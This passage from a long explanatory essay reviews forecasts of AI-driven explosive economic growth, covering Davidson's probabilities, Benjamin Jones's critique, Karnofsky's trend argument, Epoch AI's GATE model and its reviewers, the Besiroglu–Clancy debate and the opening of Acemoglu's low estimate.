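With *A* at 0.3, the fully automated economy grows more slowly than the world economy did in the 2010s. Growth of 30% a year would require *A* to be nearly five times as high. Saving more would not be enough, because even if people reinvested everything they produced, growth with *A* at 0.3 would be only 25%.

*A* depends on what an AI worker costs. If an AI worker produces $50,000 of output a year, *A* is 0.3 when the worker and all its equipment cost $167,000, and 1.4 when they cost $36,000. With these values for saving and wear, explosive growth therefore requires AI that can do every job and is cheap enough to produce output worth its own cost in about nine months.

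Better technology could bring that cost down. Davidson cites Hanson's 2001 model, in which computers replace all workers and the computers' productivity doubles every two years. In the model, annual growth rises from 4.3% to 45%.

If machines also do the research, they can speed up this progress. Suppose technology, *A*, rises each year by an amount proportional to *A*^*φ* × *K*, where *K* is the capital stock and *φ* is −2. Then *A*³ rises each year in proportion to *K*, and *A* tends to grow a third as fast as capital. A higher *A* makes capital grow faster, and faster capital growth speeds up *A*. Growth therefore accelerates, as Davidson claimed, even though ideas are getting much harder to find. If *A* starts at 0.3 and at first grows a third as fast as capital, the economy takes nearly eighty years to reach 30% growth, compared with about seventeen if *A* starts at 0.6.

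These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the conditional argument is a poor guide to timing. In this example, doubling the cost of an AI worker delays the explosion from within a generation to after most people now alive have died. Davidson recognised that growth might take a few decades to build up. He forecast whether the right kind of AI would arrive by 2080, which leaves twenty years before the end of the century, though he believed growth would respond within years.

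### Objections and replies

A common objection is that people have been automating work for more than a century without any lasting rise in growth. Davidson answered that the work still done by hand limits total output. If machines make the bread and the cheese but a person has to assemble the sandwiches, better ovens will not produce more sandwiches than that person can assemble. Automating the last step removes the limit, so going from 90% automation to 100% could matter far more than going from 80% to 90%.

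The same reasoning can count against an explosion, because a single essential task that nobody can automate may hold growth back. Davidson accepted this but thought growth could still be explosive for a while. If only care work needed people, for example, most spending would eventually go on care, and growth would fall to the rate at which care improved. Until then, output of everything else could grow extremely fast. How fast depends on how quickly machines take over the other tasks and how large a share of the economy care is at the start.

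Growth also faces limits that have little to do with labour, such as regulation, mining and transporting materials, and experiments that take time however clever the experimenter is. Davidson had less to say about these, and said he had spent very little time on the question. He pointed out that China grew by nearly 10% a year for decades, that people manage companies growing by 30%, and that bacteria can double in number in ten minutes. These examples show little about a whole economy at the technological frontier, because China was catching up with technology that already existed, a fast-growing company can hire from the rest of the economy, and bacteria can multiply without inventing anything.

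The objection most relevant to timing is that an explosion should show up in some part of the economy before it shows up in GWP. Manufacturing, for example, grew much faster than the rest of the economy before the Industrial Revolution noticeably affected total output. Tests by the economist William Nordhaus found little sign of an approaching explosion in American data, and partly for this reason Davidson was "somewhat skeptical" that one would come within two decades, by about 2040. He stressed that he did not know how early the signs should appear or exactly what they would look like. These doubts hardly changed his view of the second half of the century.

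### Davidson's probabilities

In the main text, Davidson gave a probability of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time for an explosion this century, and of more than one third that an explosion would follow if it did. Together, these gave him a probability of more than 10% that both would happen.

Davidson's fuller estimates, in Appendix G, are higher. They are for a "virtual worker", meaning AI that can do any job a top-quality human could do remotely. He thought such AI would quickly produce the robots needed for physical work. He gave a 45% chance of a virtual worker by 2080, based on a weighted average of three estimates. Cotra's method has a weight of 70%, and he read it as giving a 50% chance by that date, although her own best guess was 70%. The other two estimates, weighted 15% each, are 45% from a survey of AI researchers and 15% from his own earlier study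 of historical analogies.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| A virtual worker exists by 2080 | 45% |
| If so, AI tends to cause explosive growth | 80% |
| No unforeseen bottleneck prevents it | 75% |
| All three | 27% |

Davidson added a 2% chance of explosive growth if no such AI arrives, and rounded the total to about 30%. The shorter version, published a week before the report, has a central estimate of 25%. Appendix G sets a stricter test than the main text by requiring income per person, and not just GWP, to grow by more than 30% a year for over a decade.

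He wrote that on another day he might have put the probability as low as 15% or as high as 60%, and that he was confident only that it was above 10%. His estimate for bottlenecks looks the least secure. In the main text, he said only that the chance of a bottleneck preventing explosive growth was below 50%, while in Appendix G he used 25%, and both figures rest on little research. If that chance were 90% and his other figures stayed the same, the probability of AI-driven explosive growth would be below 4%.

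The 2% figure shows how little Davidson relied on the historical curve by itself. He thought 5–10% could also be reasonable, but even that is far below the better-than-even odds that Roodman's model and Davidson's own variant give for this century.

Davidson thought slow growth was the most likely outcome. He gave a probability of about 40% to income per person growing by less than 1.5% a year, 25% to growth staying within its recent range and 8% to a substantial rise that falls short of an explosion. In the shorter version, he describes the slow case as a world economy that doubles only every fifty years or so by 2100, or about 1.4% growth a year.

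### Benjamin Jones's review

Open Philanthropy asked several economists to comment on drafts of the report. One of them, Benjamin Jones, had written with Philippe Aghion and Charles Jones a paper on AI and growth that Davidson used heavily. Benjamin Jones praised the report's balance but thought growth of 30% was very unlikely, though he didn't give a probability.

He objected to the argument that growth has risen tenfold before and so might do so again. The ratio depends on which early growth rate we start from. A rise to 3% is tenfold from 0.3%, a hundredfold from 0.03%, and infinite from zero. We know with more confidence that growth rose by about three percentage points, and nobody has ever seen it rise by thirty.

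Davidson agreed that this weakened the argument. But he imagined two economists in 1600 discussing whether growth could ever reach 3%. One wrongly dismisses the idea because growth has only ever risen by 0.3 percentage points. Davidson suggested counting only growth rates that societies had sustained for several doublings of output, so that the starting rate could not be set arbitrarily low. The 1600 example shows that unprecedented growth rates are possible, but it doesn't help estimate how likely they are, since for most of history someone who predicted no change in the growth rate would have been right.

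Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly a thousand times richer. American income per person is now about a hundred times what a person needs to survive, so those 25 years would have to bring ten times the gains of all human history. Davidson replied that much early progress had gone into feeding more people rather than making each person richer. He preferred to say that ten years of 30% growth would bring roughly as much progress as the past century. Jones found a single decade of such growth more plausible, and calculated that a hundred years of it would make income 250 billion times higher.

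Jones's main concern was bottlenecks. Computing power per dollar had grown by more than 30% a year for decades, yet productivity growth in the United States seemed to be slowing. When people get very good at producing something, its price falls and it becomes a smaller part of the economy. Farming once made up about half of American output and now makes up a couple of per cent, although one farmer with a combine harvester can bring in 3.5 million pounds of corn in twelve hours. He doubted that full automation would be enough even if it were possible. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but more of them would not get anyone across town faster. That would require new kinds of transport, which take experiments, construction and time to develop. He also expected workers and owners who stood to lose from the changes to resist them.

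Davidson looked for ways to raise output without rebuilding everything. Some people already consumed more than $1 million worth of goods and services a year, while world income per person was about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would multiply income a hundredfold, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. Jones pointed out that this is a different argument. Most countries do not fully use existing technology, often because of corruption, conflict or weak property rights, and models of AI and growth do not explain how AI would fix those problems. Davidson answered that AI could at least make up for a shortage of skills.

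They came closest to a measurable disagreement over partial automation. Jones had calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per person would rise by only 50%. Davidson got a fourfold increase. In the formula he used, income is multiplied by

(1/*u*)^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

where *u* is the share of tasks that AI cannot do and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With *u* at one half, Davidson's value of 2/3 for *σ* gives a factor of four. Jones's 50% would require a value of about 0.37.

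A decade of 30% growth multiplies income almost fourteenfold. By Davidson's formula, AI would have to do about 73% of tasks with infinite productivity to produce such a decade. With the lower elasticity, it would have to do about 99%. The required share therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which neither of them could measure for an economy with advanced AI. The formula also holds the remaining tasks fixed. Davidson expected AI to improve those too, or to invent things that people would value more, such as ways to live much longer.

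He accepted that political resistance could cause significant delays. He did not think it would prevent explosive growth permanently, because a single region that allowed full automation would grow so fast that others would copy it or become a negligible part of the world economy.

### Karnofsky's use of the trend

Karnofsky, who had prompted Davidson's investigation, used the historical record to argue that we should not treat steady growth as normal. His *This Can't Go On* starts with a calculation from Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. At 2% a year, the world economy doubles every 35 years. After 8,200 years it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time without going faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies the size of today's.

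One reply is that economic value can grow without using more matter, since a better song can use the same number of atoms as a worse one. Karnofsky did not rule out an economy that kept growing this way, but he thought it would require a more radical change in human life than anything in history. He thought people were much more likely to run out of new ideas and resources first.

Karnofsky wrote that the current period of growth might end by fading, by speeding up until it reached physical limits, or in a catastrophe that destroyed much of the economy. An economy that doubled every year would reach those limits within about 250 years, and one that doubled every month within about twenty. He did not think gradual fading was the most likely outcome. He cited Roodman's curve and wrote that a growth explosion would arguably be "right on trend".

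The 8,200-year calculation is persuasive within its limits, but it is almost no help in predicting this century. If growth at present rates were equally likely to end at any point in the next 8,200 years, the chance of its ending before 2100 would be about 1%. We need either the long-run growth curve or an argument about AI to conclude that there is a serious chance of explosive growth in our lifetimes. Karnofsky's chart begins in 5000 BCE, so the past two centuries look like a nearly vertical line, and readers cannot see that growth stopped accelerating in the 1960s. That is the part of the record most relevant to whether explosive growth would continue the trend.

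Karnofsky later wrote, in a note on Cold Takes about Garfinkel's objections, that the data fitted accelerating growth reasonably well but ambiguously. If better data did not fit, he said, his conclusions would still look "about right", though the arguments for them would be somewhat weaker. He used the trend to give some support to the growth models in Davidson's report, and to answer people who demanded especially strong evidence for transformative AI because it would break a long record of steady growth. That answer works whether growth accelerated or went through a series of growth modes, since the steady period is short compared with the rest of history in both cases, but he thought the case somewhat stronger with accelerating growth.

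This is a reasonable position, but it makes the growth-trend argument hard to test, because a good fit counts as support for the conclusion, while a poor fit hardly changes it. By 2021 the case relied mostly on the conditional argument, which nobody can test fully until AI can replace human labour.

### What would count against each claim

| Claim | Who made it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
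| If the long-run pattern continues, output explodes around 2047 | Roodman's model; he did not endorse the date | GWP growth stays near 3%, while the curve calls for 7% in 2019 and 30% by about 2040 |
| Explosive growth is unlikely before about 2040 | Davidson, with many caveats | GWP growth passes 30% before then; growth of that kind in large sectors would be an early warning |
| Without advanced AI, growth slows this century | Davidson | Output per person in the richest countries keeps growing by about 2% a year for decades, although the number of researchers grows more slowly and AI has little effect |
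| If AI can replace human workers, explosive growth follows, with a probability of about 60% | Davidson | AI does nearly every job more cheaply than people for decades, and growth stays far below 30% |
| The chance of explosive growth by 2100 is above 10% | Davidson | No single year's figures; stalled AI progress or strong evidence of lasting bottlenecks would lower it |
| Bottlenecks make 30% growth very unlikely | Benjamin Jones | Growth rises far above its historical range while important tasks still depend on people |
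| Growth at today's rate cannot last another 10,000 years | Karnofsky | Nothing that anyone could observe this century |
| An explosion this century would be on trend | Karnofsky | Better historical data show no long acceleration, or growth stays flat or falls for several more decades; by his own account, the first of these would only weaken his wider case |

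## 2023 to 2025: takeoff models from Davidson and Epoch

The conditional argument gives no date and is little help for the years when AI can do some jobs but not others. From 2023, Davidson and several researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, tried to fill both gaps with models of computing power and automation. Roodman got his dates and growth rates by extending a curve through past output, whereas the newer models start from the price of chips, the pace of software improvement and rough guesses at how much computation it takes to automate a job. This work uses past growth mostly as supporting evidence, and some of it doesn't use past growth at all.

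### Davidson's compute-centric model

In January 2023 Davidson released *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Alexander explains the model on his blog, Astral Codex Ten.

The basic quantity is effective compute, the amount of computation used to train an AI system, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Davidson started from Cotra's estimates of how much effective compute human-level AI would need. The median was 10^35 operations, while the AI systems of the time had used about 10^24. He then guessed how much less would be enough for AI to do 20% of jobs. His guesses ranged from a tenth of the full amount to a billionth, with the most weight around a ten-thousandth.

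How fast AI crosses that gap depends on investment and on how much AI speeds up AI research. Davidson assumed that investment would surge once people saw what AI could do, at rates he took from wartime munitions production and past booms in the chip industry. To allow for research tasks that AI cannot do, he set a substitution parameter, *ρ*, to −0.5. If *ρ* is 1, inputs can replace each other completely. If it is below zero, every input is needed, and the more negative it is, the more a shortage of one input limits output. A *ρ* of −0.5 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2/3, the value Davidson had used in his exchange with Benjamin Jones.

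The model has sixteen main parameters and about fifty others, many of them guesses. Alexander found that most changes to the parameters moved the dates but kept the acceleration, although the "conservative" settings removed it.

The inputs that Alexander describes do not include records of world output, so the dispute over ancient population figures does not affect them. But the three-year estimate refers to what AI would be clever enough to do. Firms would still have to adopt it, and physical jobs such as plumbing would also require robots. If Davidson was right, AI would be able to automate everything soon after its first large effects, but how fast output would grow is a separate question.

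### Three reasons to expect an explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), both at Epoch, took up that question in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewing three arguments for explosive growth and nine against it. They kept Davidson's threshold but refined it to require GWP at least 30% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count.

One argument is that AI would bring back increasing returns. If AI can do all the work, labour becomes an input that can be accumulated again. The estimate by Bloom's team, which Davidson had also used, implies that doubling the resources for research eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Output would then more than double if doubling the workers and machines raised it by a factor of slightly more than 1.6. Copying every factory and office would raise it by a factor of 2, so the argument holds even if scarce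 land or materials reduce that factor by a fair amount.

Erdil and Besiroglu use the historical record to support the theory behind the argument. A semi-endogenous growth model explains why growth accelerated while technology limited population, why that acceleration ended as population growth slowed, and why long-run growth has never gone far above the fastest population growth. They acknowledge Garfinkel's doubts about the early data, but say they would still find the argument persuasive even if the theory turned out to be a poor account of history.

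Their next argument holds technology fixed and relies on how quickly AI workers could multiply. If people save a share *s* of output, growth passes 30% a year when an AI worker costs less than

$150,000 × *s*^(10/7)

With a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. They estimate that enough hardware to match one human brain costs about the same at 2023 prices. This match depends on the brain's computing power, estimates of which vary widely. If the brain does ten times as much computation as they assume, the worker costs $150,000, and people would have to save everything they produce. The calculation also leaves out robots and assumes that equipment wears out slowly. But hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI that arrives in the 2040s than for AI that arrives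 now.

The last argument is that AI could cause a one-off jump in output. If AI takes over 90% of tasks and *ρ* is −1, output rises a hundredfold, even though people still have to do the other 10%. Output would grow by an average of 58% a year if the change took ten years, and by less than 10% a year if it took fifty, though growth might return to normal afterwards. Erdil and Besiroglu trust this argument less than the others, partly because it assumes that AI can do unlimited amounts of the work it takes over. They estimate that the world's computing hardware in 2023 could run at most 100 million simulated workers, whereas billions of people have jobs.

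### What might stop it

They judged each of the nine objections unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. They gave the lowest ratings to the arguments that research might be harder than expected, that people might prefer human-made goods, that earlier technologies did not speed up growth, and that the laws of physics limit output. They took slow automation, scarce resources and regulation more seriously.

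Slow automation could prevent explosive growth even if AI eventually does everything. If output rose 10,000-fold over eighty years at a steady pace, growth would be about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that eighty years is implausible. They put the largest credible gap in computing power between AI's first noticeable effects on growth and full automation at about ten-billion-fold, and they think developers would cross it in thirty to forty years at most. They add that even if automation proceeded steadily, most of the growth would come towards the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. Both replies assume that computing power is what limits automation. If the limit is robots or usable data about how people do their jobs, forecasts of chip production are less useful for predicting the pace of automation.

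On scarce resources, they estimate that the world could build on about a hundred times as much land as it does now and use about a thousand times as much energy. At 30% annual growth, output rises a hundredfold in under eighteen years, so even if land use became no more efficient, there would be room for a short period of explosive growth.

They also tried to estimate the chance of an unforeseen bottleneck from history. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since the farming era, and in that time they count one new bottleneck, the limit on how fast populations can grow. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck appears before growth rises tenfold again. They settled on a much lower figure because existing estimates of the returns to scale are well above the level an explosion requires, and because the switch from human to AI workers could still produce explosive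 growth for some time even if a bottleneck did appear. The 40% figure is based directly on the growth record, but one past bottleneck is very little evidence for a probability.

On regulation, they expect AI to resemble nuclear weapons, which spread despite international agreements, more than nuclear power. Large training runs are easy to monitor, but better algorithms and cheaper chips make the same capabilities available to more people every year. They mention that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution, but smugglers defeated both bans. This shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules, such as requiring a licensed person to sign off on a diagnosis. Such rules can last for decades because the people they protect defend them.

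If each of the nine objections had a 10% chance of blocking an explosion and they were independent, the chance that none would block it would be only 39%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections are strongly related, since AI that can solve one of these problems can probably solve others, and this makes the combined risk smaller.

They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly everything people do. They thought a probability below 20% was unreasonably low, but that high confidence was unjustified because the models have never been tested in conditions like these. Their introduction gives even odds to the stronger claim that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen by 2100. The two statements are consistent only if such AI is almost certain to arrive this century, which they consider plausible but do not argue for.

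### Besiroglu and Clancy

In June 2023 the magazine *Asterisk* published *The Great Inflection?*, a written debate between Besiroglu, who defended the case, and Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade. For income per person, this means about 20% a year, or ninety years of normal progress in ten. Assuming AI that can do most or all of the tasks people now do, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%, with most of that probability at the low end of the explosive range.

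Clancy based his case on the paper by Aghion, Jones and Jones. Suppose that each new invention requires many tasks, all of them essential. Each year machines take over 1% of the tasks, and the people who used to do them move to the others. But inventing also gets harder, so each task needs 1% more work than the year before. The two effects cancel out, and growth stays at 2% a year while automation continues. This is roughly what happened in the twentieth century. In this model, growth takes off only if automation speeds up or covers every task.

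Besiroglu agreed that an explosion would probably need one or the other, so they turned to whether AI would provide it. He argued that earlier machines had each replaced a small part of production and needed costly changes to everything around them. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and developers could often improve it just by adding computing power. The computation used to train AI systems had grown about 100-million-fold in ten years. He expected it would take no more than a few decades to go from enough computing power for 20% of tasks to enough for 90%, which is far longer than Davidson's three years but still short enough for explosive growth. Clancy pointed out that the 100-million-fold increase had not yet sped up economic growth.

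Clancy instead expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Crops take time to grow and diseases take time to progress, which limits the speed of farming and clinical trials. Many jobs leave no written record for an AI to learn from, so a robot might have to train at the speed of a human apprentice. Lawyers, doctors and plumbers need licences. Some work, such as advertising against a rival, mostly cancels out. Clancy didn't think any one of these would prevent explosive growth, but thought that together they would, because the sectors AI speeds up most would become cheap and shrink as a share of the economy.

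Besiroglu replied that a world with a thousand times more research effort could launch a hundred rocket designs at once, instead of launching one and studying its failure before trying the next. He added that simulations might replace other experiments entirely. Clancy found these replies speculative. He also pointed out that the argument about regulation was circular, since the gains from AI will be large enough to overcome regulation only if AI is as powerful as Besiroglu expects. The same criticism applies to Erdil and Besiroglu's treatment of regulation.

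Besiroglu said that accelerations of this size were something of a historical norm, and pointed to the decades of double-digit growth in East Asia. Clancy accepted this as a reason not to rule out an explosion, but said that none of those episodes came from a sudden influx of intelligence, and that electricity, chemistry and computers had all left American growth at about 2%. The past century is the better guide if people keep doing some essential tasks, while the long acceleration of growth is relevant if labour can again multiply as output grows. History doesn't show which of these situations AI will create.

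By the end, Besiroglu said that any probability between 25% and 75% would strike a reasonable balance. He also put the chance of sufficiently advanced AI this century at about 80%. Multiplying that by his original 65% gives 52%, close to the even odds in the introduction to his paper with Erdil. Clancy thought economic models could show that advanced AI would raise growth, but not by how much, because economists had simplified the models to explain a very different world.

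### GATE

In March 2025 Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE) model, which covers the whole chain from spending on chips to world output. The announcement, *GATE* (2025), puts growth during automation at 2 to 20 times its recent average of about 3%, or very roughly 6% to 60% a year. The technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), divides the model into three modules.

The AI development module converts spending into effective compute. Society can buy more chips, or pay for research into better chips or software. A better chip design helps only newly made chips, while better software helps every chip already in use. Both kinds of research have diminishing returns, and expanding chip production quickly is very expensive.

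The automation module converts effective compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. GATE starts with 10% of tasks already automated. Automating every task takes a training run of about 10^36.5 operations, a figure that again comes from Cotra's work. The largest run when Epoch built the model used about 5 × 10^25. By default, AI cannot do any new tasks until effective compute is tens of thousands of times greater than in that run. Each further tenfold increase then automates about another 15% of tasks.

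This module also determines how many AI workers, or "digital workers", the economy can run. Replacing one person takes about 10^15 operations a year on the easiest tasks and about 10^24 on the hardest. With the initial computing power, the economy could run the equivalent of ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest. Automating a task on a large scale therefore requires enough chips as well as the ability to automate it.

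The macroeconomic module produces output by combining the tasks, whether done by people or AI systems, with buildings and machinery. An imaginary planner decides how much of the output people consume and how much goes into ordinary capital, chips and research, to make people as well off as possible over time. Investing more in AI increases automation and output, and the planner reinvests part of that output in AI. Once AI can do every task, GATE closely resembles the fully automated economy in Davidson's 2021 report, where reinvestment alone keeps growth going.

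GATE doesn't use the historical growth curve as an input or as support, and it doesn't produce hyperbolic growth, because productivity outside AI stays constant. Epoch left out AI's effect on research in general, partly because including it would often make growth hyperbolic, and the planner's problem is very hard to solve when future consumption has no limit. GATE therefore lacks the feedback from output to ideas that drives growth in the usual explanation of Roodman's curve. Its growth comes from adding AI workers and capital. Epoch thinks leaving out AI's effect on research probably makes the results too conservative.

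In GATE, bottlenecks between tasks depend on *ρ*, which is −0.65 by default. Epoch based this value on published elasticities of 0.45 to 0.87, which correspond to values of *ρ* between about −1.2 and −0.15. As Erdil and Besiroglu explain, those elasticities measure how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy. GATE instead uses them for how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and that could change as AI improves.

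### Growth before full automation

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, June 2025) gives Epoch's interpretation of the results. Potlogea and Ho had expected explosive growth at full automation, because AI workers can multiply much faster than people, but they were surprised by how early growth sped up. With the default settings, annual growth can exceed 20% when AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% when AI can do somewhere between 50% and 70% of them.

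They then turned on three optional brakes:

- AI developers see only part of the benefit of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks.
- People whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three on, when AI can do 40% of tasks, growth is still 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth passes 30% only around full automation.

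The most impressive result is that growth still reaches 12% under the third brake, which is deliberately extreme. But the second brake is weaker than it sounds, because it changes what investors believe while AI still goes on to automate everything in the simulation. None of these runs tests a world in which AI can never do some tasks, which is what many sceptics expect.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

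A short calculation shows how automating 30% of tasks can lead to growth of 20% a year. It ignores capital and treats output as a combination of tasks:

output = (average of *x*^*ρ* over all tasks)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *x* is the amount of work that goes into each task, and *ρ* is −0.65. At first every task gets one unit of work, so output is 1.

Now suppose machines can do unlimited amounts of 30% of the tasks. Since *ρ* is negative, *x*^*ρ* gets closer to zero as *x* grows, so these tasks add nothing to the average. The people who used to do them move to the other 70%, and each of those tasks now gets 1/0.7 = 1.43 units of work. This gives

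average = 0.7 × 1.43^(−0.65) = 0.555

output = 0.555^(−1/0.65) = 2.47

Output is about 2.5 times as high as before. If the increase takes five years, growth is 20% a year. If automation then stops, so does this source of growth, and output stays at its new level.

The general formula, which Erdil and Besiroglu use for their one-off jump, multiplies output by

(1/*u*)^((1 − *ρ*)/(−*ρ*))

where *u* is the share of tasks that people still do. With *ρ* at −0.65 the exponent is 2.54.

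| Share of tasks automated | Output multiplied by | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years | Yearly growth if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 20% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 5.8 | 42% | 9.2% |
| 70% | 21 | 84% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 345 | 222% | 34% |

Growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. Automating 30% of tasks over twenty years gives growth that many poorer countries have matched, and even if 70% are automated in that time, average growth stays below the threshold for explosive growth. Under the formula, growth comes late because each 1% of all tasks becomes a larger share of the tasks left to automate. If machines take over 1% of all tasks every year, they add about 2.5 percentage points to annual growth at the beginning, 5 when half the tasks are left and 25 when a tenth are left.

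Even tight bottlenecks allow large output gains at this early stage. The technical paper treats −5 as the most severe plausible value for *ρ*, and at that value automating 30% of tasks still raises output by 53%. However tight the bottleneck, output rises by at least 43%, because displaced workers move to the remaining tasks and increase the labor on each by that much. If they can't move, output reaches only 1.7 times its starting level with *ρ* at −0.65, and average annual growth over the five years falls from 20% to about 12%. Davidson's formula in his exchange with Jones left out this movement of workers.

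Other adjustments also lower the result. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated, and going from 10% to 30% multiplies output by 1.9, or about 14% growth a year over five years. Labour has a weight of 65% in GATE's output and capital, such as buildings and machinery, has 35%, so if capital stayed fixed, the 2.5-fold increase would shrink to 1.8-fold. The calculation also assumes that machines can do as much of the automated work as is wanted, which requires a great many chips. GATE includes capital and limits on chips, and growth still exceeds 20% at 30% automation because the model's planner invests so heavily that AI advances very quickly.

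### Results that Epoch did not believe

With the default settings, GWP grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional on the model's assumptions rather than as its own forecasts, and warns that the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern.

The investment figures are even harder to believe. In the March announcement, the planner immediately puts nearly $20 trillion a year into AI, about a fifth of world output, which Epoch called unrealistic. In June, Potlogea and Ho put the optimal investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. That is roughly eighty times existing spending on AI chips and on hardware and software research, for which the technical paper's estimates add up to about $300 billion a year. When the model assumes that developers ignore part of the benefit of their research and that investors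 are unsure about automation, the share of output going to AI falls from 24% to about 15%, which is still far more than investors have ever put in.

The sums are so large because workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year. Getting AI that could do all their work even a few years sooner would be worth a huge investment. Potlogea and Ho therefore took the $25 trillion partly as evidence that the world is investing too little. But they also listed reasons why investors might hold back, including future taxes and regulation, the unknown cost of robots, and a tendency to assume that things will stay normal. They admitted that investors might also see a flaw in the model.

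That last possibility deserves more weight than they give it. Investment is one of the few things in GATE that we can check now, and the model's figure is far too high. This error also affects the growth figures, because investment on this scale makes automation so fast in the model. If society spends a small fraction of what the planner would, automation takes longer, and the arithmetic above shows how much that can lower growth. The error matters much less for the claim that growth would be very high once AI can do everything, because that claim depends more on what AI workers cost.

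### Golub and Greenblatt

Epoch asked outsiders to review the technical paper, and the two longest reviews criticise it from opposite directions. The economist Ben Golub, in a review that Epoch published, called GATE an impressive achievement and thought a leading economics journal might accept it. He particularly liked that it separates improvements in chips from improvements in software.

Golub's most serious objection was that *ρ* never changes. An AI system might begin by doing routine work that makes experienced staff more valuable, and later manage or replace them. The relation between people and AI would then reverse partway through the period GATE covers, and Golub thought many of the model's broad conclusions might not hold if that happened. He also wanted Epoch to consider new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones, such as taking part in trials of drugs that AI has designed.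 These would keep adding to the work left for people, which the model assumes can only shrink.

Golub also disliked the idea of "accumulating" labour. An AI worker is a program that someone can start or stop, so the economy builds up chips, software and ideas rather than workers. This is partly a matter of wording, but a larger AI workforce does have to come from factories that make physical equipment. He also questioned whether society invests too little in AI research. Developers miss out on some of the benefits of their work, but they don't bear the risks it creates for everyone else, so slower development might be better.

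Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought GATE's projections were far too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says the model in effect leaves out AI that is faster or better than people at research, which he considers a fatal flaw. Such AI might find ways to build chip factories much more quickly, or to do without them. He ran the most aggressive preset on the website, the 95th-percentile scenario, and found that it projected much slower progress than his median expectation. He spent only about three hours on the review and skimmed parts of the paper, so he was not always sure what the model included.

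Greenblatt's criticism leads to the idea of a software explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software so quickly that they become vastly more capable without many new chips. In the usual version, the rest of the economy barely changes while this happens. Potlogea and Ho say that GATE cannot produce this, because software in the model can improve by several orders of magnitude within a year only if the whole economy grows by more than 1,000% a year.

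Davidson had been sceptical of explosive growth before about 2040 partly because he expected signs of it to appear in the economy first. A software explosion might leave very little time for such signs, because AI could go from helping with research to doing every job through better software alone. But output would still depend on how fast people and machines could build robots, power stations and factories. Someone can therefore reject the software explosion and still expect explosive growth. By April 2025 Erdil and Besiroglu had left Epoch to found Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced them as people who found an intelligence explosion implausible and expected advanced AI only after 2045, but were convinced that explosive growth would come.

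### Epoch's case for moderate confidence

Potlogea and Ho took the criticism from both sides as a reason for moderation. They said that people who are almost certain that explosive growth will or won't happen are probably more confident than the evidence justifies. Their examples of extreme views were a chance below 1%, or above 99%, that growth above 30% is possible this century. Few people in this debate hold either view. Davidson's 30%, Clancy's 10% to 20% if AI can do most human work, and Besiroglu's 65% on the same condition all fall in between, so this conclusion is little help in choosing among these estimates.

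Epoch's researchers criticised the sceptics more than the enthusiasts. They had added what they knew about AI to a standard economic model and tried to include the sceptics' objections, and growth still accelerated more often than not. They also worried that adding bottlenecks until the results looked normal would only force the model to give the answer they wanted. That is a fair concern, but every run assumes that enough computing power can automate any task, and that AI can replace people in physical work without the cost of robots. Agreement among the runs is therefore not evidence that those assumptions are right. The sceptics they had in mind included the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expected AI to add less than 2% to American GDP over ten years, and much of that disagreement is about how many tasks AI will take over.

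## 2024 to 2026: economists' estimates and the case for bottlenecks

While Epoch's researchers were modelling growth above 20% a year, most economists who estimated AI's effect expected it to add less than one percentage point to annual growth. They mostly estimated what existing AI tools would save on tasks those tools already suited, whereas the takeoff models assume that automation continues until machines can do everything. Some economists have also studied what would happen under that assumption, and their models are a better test of the conditional argument.

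### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low estimate comes from Acemoglu's 2024 working paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He used a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving on one task raises productivity in the whole economy in proportion to that task's share of output. The gain in total factor productivity (TFP), meaning output per unit of labour and capital combined, is then

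TFP gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on them

For the share, as a critical forum post called *contra acemoglu on ai* explains, Acemoglu combined two studies. One found that AI could affect about 20% of tasks. He used the other to estimate that firms could profitably automate 23% of those, which makes 4.6% of all tasks. In an op-ed, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*, he took the cost saving from studies of ChatGPT on simple writing tasks and of AI assistants in customer service. On average these tools cut labour costs by 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving was 14.4%. The result is

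4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over ten years

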